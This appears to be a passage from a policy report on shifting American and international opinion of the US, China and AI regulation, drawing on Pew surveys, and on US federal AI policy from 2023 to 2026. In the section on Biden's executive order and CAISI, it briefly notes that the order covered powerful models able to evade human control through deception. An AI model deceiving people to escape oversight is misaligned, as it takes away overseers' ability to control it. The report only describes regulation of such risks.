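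The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in Anthropic's contracts lasted as long as the Pentagon accepted them. OpenAI said its replacement deal contained similar limits and additional ones. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI could enforce them only by ending the contract if the government broke its terms. Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away, and the Pentagon responded by trying to stop its own contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

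## Views of the United States and China

Public opinion of a foreign country can change as abruptly as officials' opinion of a company. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, the share of Canadians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 54% to 34%. A government may struggle to defend an AI agreement to voters who distrust the country it signed with.

### Americans on China

Pew Research Center has asked Americans for their opinion of China since 2005, by telephone until 2020 and through its online panel since then. Because people rate China more harshly online, the two sets of figures that Silver and Clancy give are not directly comparable:

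| Favourable view of China (%) | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, telephone | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| 2008, telephone | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 2011, telephone | 52 | 48 | 55 |
| 2018, telephone | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| 2019, telephone | 26 | 20 | 30 |
| March 2020, telephone | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| March 2020, online | 19 | 15 | 22 |
| 2023, online | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| 2025, online | 21 | 16 | 26 |
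| 2026, online | 27 | 18 | 34 |

American opinion of China had already recovered once, between 2008 and 2011, but then fell 11 points in a single year. The steepest drop, 12 points between spring 2018 and spring 2019, came during President Trump's first trade war with China. Most of the decline happened before the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic made opinion worse, and the share of Americans with a favorable view in telephone surveys fell to 22% by summer 2020.

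In online surveys, favourable opinion was 8 points higher in 2026 than in March 2020. The 27% recorded online in 2026 is not directly comparable with the 27% recorded by telephone in March 2020, when telephone respondents were 8 points more favourable than online ones. If that difference still holds, a telephone survey in 2026 would have given about 35%, close to the 38% of 2018. This is a rough guess, because the difference may have changed in six years.

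Democrats account for most of the recent improvement in Americans' views of China. Since 2023, the share with a favourable view has risen by 16 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, which has doubled the partisan gap. In the last year it rose by 8 points among Democrats, while the 2-point rise among Republicans was within the margin of error. Views differ by age almost as much as by party, with 34% of adults under 50 favourable to China, compared with 19% of older adults. The age difference is especially large among Republicans. In January 2026, 55% of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans.

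Elite cues don't easily explain why Republicans warmed to China when they did. The share of Republicans with a favourable view of China rose from 9% to 16% between spring 2024 and spring 2025, as Trump returned to office and began raising tariffs on Chinese goods. One guess is that Republicans may have worried less about China with a president they trusted in charge. In March 2026, 71% of Republicans were confident that Trump would make good decisions about China, compared with 11% of Democrats. Another guess is that some Democrats may think better of China because they dislike the president who is confronting it.

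Most Americans still see China as a rival. The share who call it an enemy fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026, but 60% call it a competitor and only about a tenth call it a partner. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

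Americans disagree about how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30, the group whose concern about AI has risen fastest.

### Other countries on both powers

In much of the world, opinion of the United States has fallen while opinion of China has risen. Between February 8 and May 13, 2026, Pew surveyed 42,151 people in 36 places outside the United States, which it counts as countries. It used telephone, online or face-to-face interviews, depending on the country, and the margins of error ranged from 2.3 to 5.5 points, according to NPR (2026). Pew has surveyed 20 of these countries every year since 2023, and Schulman and colleagues give their medians:

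| Median of 20 countries (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the United States | 58 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Favourable view of China | 32 | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Confidence in the US president (Biden, then Trump from 2025) | 54 | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Confidence in China's president, Xi Jinping | 19 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

In 2023 the United States led China by 26 points, and by 2026 it trailed by 10. Over that period the United States fell 22 points and China rose 14. The US decline began under Joe Biden but sped up after Donald Trump returned to office.

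A median is the figure for the middle country when all of them are put in order, so Sweden counts as much as Indonesia despite its smaller population. The median also depends on which countries are included. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 51% favourable to China across all 36 countries and the United States. That is 13 points above the 38% for 2025, but the rise in the 20 countries that Pew surveyed both times was 8 points.

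China had the better rating in 25 of the 36 countries. The United States was ahead in six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. People in richer countries generally view China less favourably (the correlation between national income per person and favourable opinion is −0.50). The share with a favourable view of China ranges from 11% in Japan to 90% in Pakistan. Singapore, the richest country in the survey, is an exception to the income pattern at 73%.

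China's image has worsened in some countries. In Israel, the share with a favourable view fell from 66% in 2019 to 19%, and in Thailand it fell by 11 points in the latest survey. Elsewhere it has risen quickly, including by 17 points in a year in Spain. People can view China more favourably without approving of how it governs. A median of only 26% think the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms. The figure for the United States is 39%, after steep falls in many countries since 2021.

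National averages can hide sharp divisions. In Nigeria, the share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 78% to 63% in a year. Among Muslims it fell from 73% to 36%, while 82% of Christians still had a favourable view, as Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026) report in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*.

The war with Iran probably made the 2026 figures for the United States worse. It began on February 28, before most or all of the interviews in every country. Wike and colleagues found that attitudes to the United States became more negative in some countries as the war and interviewing continued. According to Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds*, Laura Silver of Pew saw a link between the outbreak of war and lower confidence in Trump. The United States had already lost 10 points by spring 2025, before the war began.

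### Canada

Canadians' opinions of both countries have changed more than most, and Pew Research Center's *Canadians and Mexicans now view China more positively than the U.S.* covers more than two decades of them:

| Canadians with a favourable view (%) | 2009 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the United States | 68 | 64 | 43 | 35 | 61 | 57 | 54 | 34 | 33 |
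| Of China | 54 | 45 | 47 | 22 | 23 | 14 | 21 | 34 | 44 |

Almost all of the recent fall in Canadians' rating of the United States came in one year, as Trump returned to office, imposed tariffs and talked of annexing Canada. The rating then levelled off. China's rating had begun to rise a year earlier, and it gained another 10 points after the US rating stopped falling. Disappointment with the United States therefore can't fully explain why Canadians view China more favourably. Much of China's gain looks like a recovery from an unusually low point. In 2018, before China detained two Canadians in a diplomatic dispute, 44% of Canadians viewed it favourably, the same share as in 2026.

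Young Canadians have the most favourable views of China. Among those under 35, 61% have a good opinion of China and 32% of the United States. Among those aged 50 and over, the figures are 39% and 27%. Since 2025, views of China have improved among Canadians on the left and in the centre and hardly changed among those on the right.

Trust fell even more than favourability. The share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner dropped from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as ‘reliable’ as global confidence in Washington sags* (Malone, 2026) gives the tariffs and annexation threats as context.

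But measuring from 2022 makes the Canadian decline look larger. That year's survey came soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the share of people calling the United States reliable had jumped since 2021 in several allied countries, by 25 points in South Korea and 21 in Sweden. Measured from 2021, when the Canadian share was 68%, the decline is 33 points instead of 48, which is still very large. Canadians also know how much they depend on the United States. In 2025 they named it as both their country's top ally and its top threat.

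### How quickly America's image recovers

The American image abroad has collapsed and recovered twice since 2002. These figures come from the long series that Wike and colleagues published:

| Favourable view of the United States (%) | 2002 | March 2003 | 2008 | 2009 | 2016 | 2017 | Summer 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 61 | 25 | 31 | 64 | 56 | 35 | 26 | 59 | 27 |
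| France | 63 | 31 | 42 | 74 | 64 | 46 | 31 | 65 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 49 | 53 | 69 | 61 | 50 | 41 | 64 | 41 |
| Spain | – | 13 | 33 | 58 | 59 | 31 | 40 | 62 | 30 |
| Japan | 72 | – | 50 | 60 | 71 | 57 | 42 | 71 | 50 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 12 | 15 | – | 18 | – | – | 13 |

The first collapse in favourable opinion of the United States came with the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Part of it reversed within weeks. By May, favourable opinion had returned to 45% in Germany and 70% in Britain, although George W. Bush was still president and American troops were still in Iraq. But German opinion fell again, to 30% in 2007, and did not recover until Bush had left office. If the war with Iran had a similar effect, part of the 2026 fall may already have reversed, but the earlier part may not reverse while Trump is president.

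Barack Obama's election brought a very fast recovery in foreign opinion of the United States. Pew surveyed nearly 27,000 people in May and June 2009, four to five months after he took office, and found that the share of Germans with a favourable view of the country had doubled in a year. Pew Research Center's *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009) attributes the improvement much more to confidence in Obama himself than to support for his policies. In Indonesia, where he had family ties, the favourable share rose from 37% to 63%, according to Kohut (2010).

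The recovery largely did not occur in Turkey, Pakistan and the Palestinian territories. In Turkey, up to 38% of people said Obama's election had given them a better opinion of the United States, but the share with a favourable view rose by only 3 points. Some may have moved from a very bad opinion to a somewhat bad one, or may have been describing their view of Obama. In Israel, the share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 76% before Obama's speech to the Muslim world in Cairo that June to 63% afterwards.

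Opinion of the United States fell again in many countries when Trump took office in 2017, and recovered when Biden replaced him. In 12 countries that Pew surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, the median share of people with a favourable view rose from 34% to 62%, according to Pew Research Center's *America’s Image Abroad Rebounds With Transition From Trump to Biden* (2021). Much of this recovery happened before Biden took office. Pew also surveyed France, Germany and Britain in late 2020, just after the election, and the favourable share in France had already risen from 31% to 50%, more than half of its eventual recovery.

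The evidence from 2021 comes almost entirely from rich countries, because the pandemic prevented face-to-face interviews in many others. Even in these rich countries, views of the United States had only partly recovered. A median of 56% across 16 publics called it a "somewhat" reliable partner, and only 11% called it "very" reliable. The share of Germans who thought the American government respected its people's freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 35% in 2018, then rose to 62% in 2021. Part of the fall came under Obama, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance.

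Opinion of the United States can also decline under a popular president. In France, the share with a favourable view fell from 65% in Biden's first year to 46% in his last. Opinion seems to rise or fall sharply when the president changes, while other events keep moving it between elections.

The president may now matter more than before. Within each country, Pew calculates the correlation between people's opinion of the United States and their confidence in its president. Pew Research Center's *In Trump’s second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* gives these figures:

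| Correlation | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 23 countries | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Canada | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Mexico | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one opinion that goes along with variation in the other. That share rose from about 12% in 2024 to 30% in 2026 in the median country, and from almost nothing to about half in Canada. The link is also stronger than in Trump's first term, so his personality alone does not explain it. These correlations cannot show whether people dislike the United States because of Trump or distrust him because they already disliked the United States.

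If Trump is the reason opinion is low, his successor could improve America's image quickly. German, French and British opinion in 2026 is close to its level in summer 2020, just before the last recovery. But there have been only two recoveries to generalise from, and both ended under the next unpopular president. An ally considering a ten-year promise from Washington could reasonably expect its public's opinion of the United States to reverse at least once in that time.

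Views of China have swung widely without a change of leader. Under Xi, who has been in power since 2012, Canadian opinion of China fell by about 30 points and then recovered almost completely.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States between January 8 and April 26. The median share expressing trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. More people distrusted than trusted the United States, and the same was true of China.

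The EU's advantage is only partly due to loyalty among its own citizens. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member states surveyed, compared with 48% in the other countries. Trust varied widely within the EU, from about 70% in Germany and the Netherlands to about 40% in Greece and Italy. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%), though trust in the US government was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%). Only 13% of Americans trusted China.

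These answers partly reflect what people think of each country in general. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Few people know much about American or Chinese AI rules, so many were probably giving their opinion of the country rather than of its AI rules.

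Trust in the United States as a regulator has therefore probably fallen since early 2025. We can estimate by how much if we assume that people who turn against the country adopt the views of those who already disliked it:

change in trust ≈ change in favourable share × difference in trust between the two groups

In Turkey, the favourable share fell by 12 points between 2025 and 2026, and trust differed by 45 points between people with favourable and unfavourable views. The fall in favourability should have reduced trust by about 5 points (12 × 0.45). So even a large drop in a country's popularity may only modestly reduce trust in it as a regulator, unless its AI policy also changes people's minds.

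The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a newer Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI, compared with 47% in the 2025 survey. The 20-point difference measures how far trust fell only if Pew used the same question and answer options both times.

### Leaders and the public

Officials who negotiate agreements may see foreign countries differently than their voters do. Since the 1970s, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs has periodically asked the American public and foreign-policy leaders, including officials, academics and business executives, the same questions. Leaders have generally supported free trade more than the public has, while the public has cared more about protecting American jobs.

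In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer analysed 12 rounds of paired surveys of leaders and the public, covering 43 years. He concluded that many of the differences between the two groups came from basic characteristics, such as education and sex, and not from leaders' expertise. He also compared 162 results from experiments on both groups and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently leaders and the public make decisions.

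If he is right, American leaders are probably more eager than the public to win the AI race. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 50% of men called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 36% of women. So did 50% of graduates, compared with 39% of people without a degree, and older people were more likely to say so than younger ones. Members of Congress are mostly older men with degrees, so they would lean towards competition with China even if holding office had not changed their views.

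It is harder to tell whether leaders change their minds along with the public. The paired surveys are often years apart, so they cannot show whose views changed first, and both groups may be reacting to the same events. Leaders can also act without waiting for public opinion to change. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and his administration later agreed to talks with China on AI, although 71% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China that spring. Most Republicans trusted him to handle China, which probably made it easier for him to negotiate with a country that most of them disliked.

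## American policymakers and parties on AI

Surveys of officials seldom repeat their questions. On AI, the main American exception is a pair of surveys of local politicians, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

CivicPulse, a non-profit organisation that surveys local officials, drew random samples of people elected in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It questioned 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The results come from Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*:

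| Local officials (%) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government should regulate AI** | 56 | 74 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| **AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative** | 35 | 55 |
| **It will be positive** | 37 | 22 |

CivicPulse took a fresh sample each time, so the surveys cannot show which officials changed their minds. But support for regulation rose by 18 points, and with samples this large, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6. The second sample was also slightly more Republican, which should have lowered support. Turnover is not a plausible explanation either. If a quarter of officials had been replaced between the surveys and nobody else had changed position, support among the newcomers would have had to be 72 points higher than among their predecessors (18 ÷ 0.25). Unless very different kinds of officials replied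 in the second year, many sitting officials must have changed their minds.

Whether the parties converged is less certain. The partisan gap fell from 32 points to 16, but after adjusting for age, education and other differences, Hatz and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans and Democrats had moved by the same amount.

ChatGPT seems the likely cause of the change, as it does for the public's jump in concern at about the same time, but the surveys cannot show how much of the change it caused. All the officials lived through the same year, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. GPT-4 and new chatbots from Microsoft and Google also came out between the surveys.

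The clearest change was in officials' general attitude. The main analysis found no significant change in their views on any specific policy, such as a tax on robots, or any specific effect, such as job losses. This is weak evidence that those views stayed the same, because each official answered only five of the fifteen policy questions and the researchers applied a strict correction for running many tests. A second analysis, which treated "don't know" as a missing answer instead of a neutral one, found that officials' expectations of AI's benefits fell significantly and their expectations of harm to the country rose. Officials probably became more pessimistic about particular effects, but there is still no good evidence that their support for particular policies grew.

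The officials may also have held some of these opinions weakly. About half did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and most thought their local government was unlikely to face any such decisions in the next few years.

### How agreement in the states narrowed

State legislators have made many more decisions about AI than local officials have. In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines the survey answers with a close reading of four legislative debates.

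In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But fewer than 2% of those invited took part, including only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The survey could detect only a partisan gap larger than about 18 points, so it could have missed a considerable difference.

Some gaps between the parties were large enough to detect. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, as opposed to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The parties gave similar answers about self-driving cars.

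The four debates, in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, all led to new laws between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues use them to identify four triggers of party division: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill falls into.

The main dispute in Idaho's 2019 debate was how to define the problem with software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. A bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem. The Republican sponsor then emphasised secrecy instead, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed a bill that opened the software's documents to public inspection.

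In Illinois, Republican opposition to rules on AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI alone to choose people for in-person interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it included no penalties.

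In 2021, a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing divided interest groups along familiar lines. Ten insurance associations opposed it or demanded major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition with some Republican support. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the restrictions, and only two witnesses testified against them.

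The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which took it partly outside the usual arguments about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", or placing an issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. The tactic was possible because AI did not yet belong to any one policy area.

Industry lobbying could also lead Republicans to support regulation. A trade group for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft Idaho's law, because courts that relied on the software might release more defendants without bail. Republicans who listened to business could therefore support the same bill as Democrats who worried about AI.

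Much of the early agreement was what Jacobson and colleagues call "pseudo-consensus". Both parties could vote for a rule that only required companies to inform people, because some Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards stronger rules, while some Republicans may have hoped it would prevent them. If so, the agreement would last only until someone proposed stronger rules. Jacobson and colleagues add that AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, such as racial justice, and that AI developers, who had been poorly organised, learned to lobby effectively.

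This account is plausible, but the detailed evidence for it ends in 2022. Only the Illinois case shows agreement narrowing as the rules became stronger. In Colorado, a party-line vote was followed within a year by a cross-party one. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not tell whether party conflict had stopped others from passing. Still, their account fits what local officials said in 2023. By then, most Republican officials accepted that government should regulate AI, but across the two surveys they were much less willing than Democrats to support specific measures, including safety rules for AI systems in use.

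### Confidence follows the presidency

Support for regulation is not the same as confidence in the people who would carry it out. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026, under Donald Trump:

| Little or no confidence (%) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **In the US government to regulate AI effectively** | 62 | 67 |
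| Republicans | 70 | 61 |
| Democrats | 54 | 74 |
| **In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | 59 | 59 |
| Republicans | 60 | 53 |
| Democrats | 59 | 65 |

The share of Americans who lacked confidence in the government rose by only 5 points, so most of the 20-point difference between Pew's 2025 and 2026 figures for distrust of the government is probably due to Pew asking a different question. Despite the small national change, Republicans went from 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful.

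A simpler explanation for these shifts than policy is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration dropping safety-testing requirements in January 2025, but that would not easily explain why Republicans gained confidence in the government's ability to regulate while it was regulating less. The partisan effect has limits, since 61% of Republicans still had little or no confidence with a Republican in the White House.

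Confidence in AI companies also split by party, although the national figure did not change. Republicans and Democrats had almost the same level of confidence in 2024 but were 12 points apart by 2026. The companies' closeness to the Trump administration is a likely reason.

Views of the technology itself were less partisan. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. At that point, the parties still disagreed about whether this government could deal with that concern.

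### Where members of Congress stand

In 2024 the leaders of the House of Representatives appointed twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats to a task force on AI, and all of them endorsed its 85 recommendations. Two years later Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, found far less agreement in public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress. Mathur classified each member as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

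Mathur calls her method subjective, and it covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress. Those with nothing on record may care less about AI or hold less partisan views. She asked every member to check their classification, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed after their staff objected. Without those changes, roughly two-thirds of the Democrats would have counted as critical. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

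Judging by the objections, many Democrats did not want to be known for opposing AI, even as the public was turning against data centres. Their reasons may include campaign money from the AI industry and fear of falling behind China.

Because nobody made a similar record in 2023 or 2024, the evidence of change comes mainly from members' memories. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that much of the cooperation had "ground to a halt" and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. A Democrat has an obvious reason to blame Trump, but Republicans also described a divide, saying Democrats wanted more regulation than Republicans did.

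Congressional aides, who draft much of the legislation, seem less divided. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* puts support at 57.5% among aides to Republicans and 57% among aides to Democrats. Another 37% of aides wanted federal rules only, which was Trump's position.

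These results deserve caution because HillFaith, a Christian ministry for congressional staff, does not say how many aides answered, and because the question described the mix as a "reasonable combination", which few people would want to reject. HillFaith also reports a separate, undated survey in which 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides said that government, not private industry, should regulate AI. Their answers don't show how strict they wanted the rules to be.

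Few senior congressional staff expected Congress to act on AI. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that in April 2026, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended. An earlier edition, from about spring 2024, found that 13% expected AI regulation to pass that year. The questions differ, but expectations were very low both times, including in the year of the task force. Early cooperation had produced recommendations that nearly everyone could support, but hardly anyone expected them to become law.

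Republican officials also use AI more often than Democratic officials. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used it every day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. Among the public, heavy users are more hopeful about AI, so this difference in use could widen the gap between the parties. But people who already like AI may also choose to use it more.

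### An ordinary party issue?

On an ordinary party issue, leaders take opposite sides and their supporters follow. House leaders took opposite sides on AI in September 2026, after AI companies warned about their own technology. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and ruled out a moratorium because of competition with China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for Congress to act immediately. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) also reports that Republicans had not agreed on an approach and that Democrats seemed ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

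Some of the Democrats' criticism may come from being in opposition. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties tended to emphasise threats and regulation. This held after allowing for country, year and type of party. If the same is true in the United States, Democrats would become less critical of AI, and Republicans more so, once Democrats returned to power.

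But being out of the White House cannot explain the whole difference between the parties. In spring 2022, under a Democratic president, Democratic local officials were 32 percentage points more likely than Republican ones to want AI regulated. State legislators of the two parties also differed over formal regulation that winter. Democrats' preference for stricter rules therefore seems fairly stable, while confidence in the regulator changes with the president.

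Voters are less divided by party over AI regulation than their representatives are. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats in competitive states and districts wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Most Republican voters nationally also wanted stricter regulation in October. Republican members of Congress who favour light regulation are following their president or their own convictions more than their voters.

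State politicians of both parties are closer to this public mood. Early in 2026, legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and restrain data centres, according to Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). Party conflict in Washington had therefore not ended cooperation in the states. This does not disprove what Jacobson and colleagues found, since legislators can all want rules and still split over the details.

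Disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI rules also crosses party lines. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose attaching such a measure to the annual defence bill. Some Republicans who defend states' rights also oppose it, though their House leaders support it. This alliance could easily be another pseudo-consensus, because its members agree that states should keep their powers but not necessarily on how states should use them. It is strong enough to block a federal ban on state rules, but much less useful for writing a federal law.

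The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two bipartisan alliances that could form. One would join left-wing Democrats with populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies, and might pause AI development or block data centres. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, both called for restrictions at an event in September. The other would join moderates who want to spread the use of AI with some safeguards. The think tank, which favours innovation, prefers the second alliance. It does not estimate how many members of Congress would join either.

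Among the members NOTUS classified, fewer than 18 Republicans were critical of AI and at most about 20 Democrats were positive, so each alliance would start with few committed members from one of the parties. More than a quarter of the Democrats had mixed views, as did a smaller share of the Republicans. These figures are rough, but by them a moderate alliance has more people to recruit. Many of those people had just asked not to be called critical, though, and it may be hard to get them to commit to an actual bill.

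## US federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Congress did little to regulate AI developers between 2023 and 2026, so most federal policy came from executive orders. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only if a law already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden's main order on AI was in force for less than fifteen months.

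### Reporting duties under Biden

Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. Published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it mostly assigned work to federal agencies. But section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

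Developers had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

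Until Commerce chose its own thresholds, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing the main model threshold by the cluster threshold gives a training time:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

A cluster at the threshold could therefore train a model at the threshold in about 12 days at full capacity, or in five weeks at a third of capacity. The government would learn from the cluster reports who could train such a model quickly, and from the model reports who was training one.

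The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. Only Congress could repeal that law, but any president could stop applying it to AI.

### What the revocation undid

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The introduction criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but does not mention AI.

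Trump gave his reasons three days later in a second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". The review was necessary because agencies' guidance and rules do not automatically lapse when a president cancels the order behind them. Some of that work was to continue in a different form. For example, the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

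The revocation ended the reporting duties but left the underlying legal powers in place, including the Defense Production Act. Biden had also planned to use emergency powers from a 2015 order on cyberattacks to make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency declared in that order "remains in effect". A later president could therefore bring back similar duties about as quickly as Trump removed them.

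### A safety institute under a new name

The Biden administration had also set up the US AI Safety Institute to work on AI risks within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

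CAISI kept much of its predecessor's work. It stayed within NIST, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it would continue to write guidance and test and evaluate AI systems. Its agreements with developers would be voluntary. Lutnick also gave it new tasks, including assessing rival countries' AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

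The list of dangers did get shorter. Lutnick's statement names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks CAISI should focus on. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI, whereas Biden's order had covered any powerful model that could use deception to escape human control.

Testing before release survived the change of president. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for national security risks, and that the process began under Biden. It also describes a significant concentration of technical expertise at CAISI, though we can't tell from this how many of the original staff stayed. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that use or build AI, predates Biden's order, so it did not depend on the order either.

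The voluntary agreements probably survived because nobody had much reason to oppose them. Developers had chosen to take part, and the new administration could use the same testers to compare American and Chinese models. But the agreements have little legal protection. Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed the institute's purpose by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same.

### The fight over state laws

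Once the federal reporting duties were gone, developers had more to fear from state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use Trump's tax and spending bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

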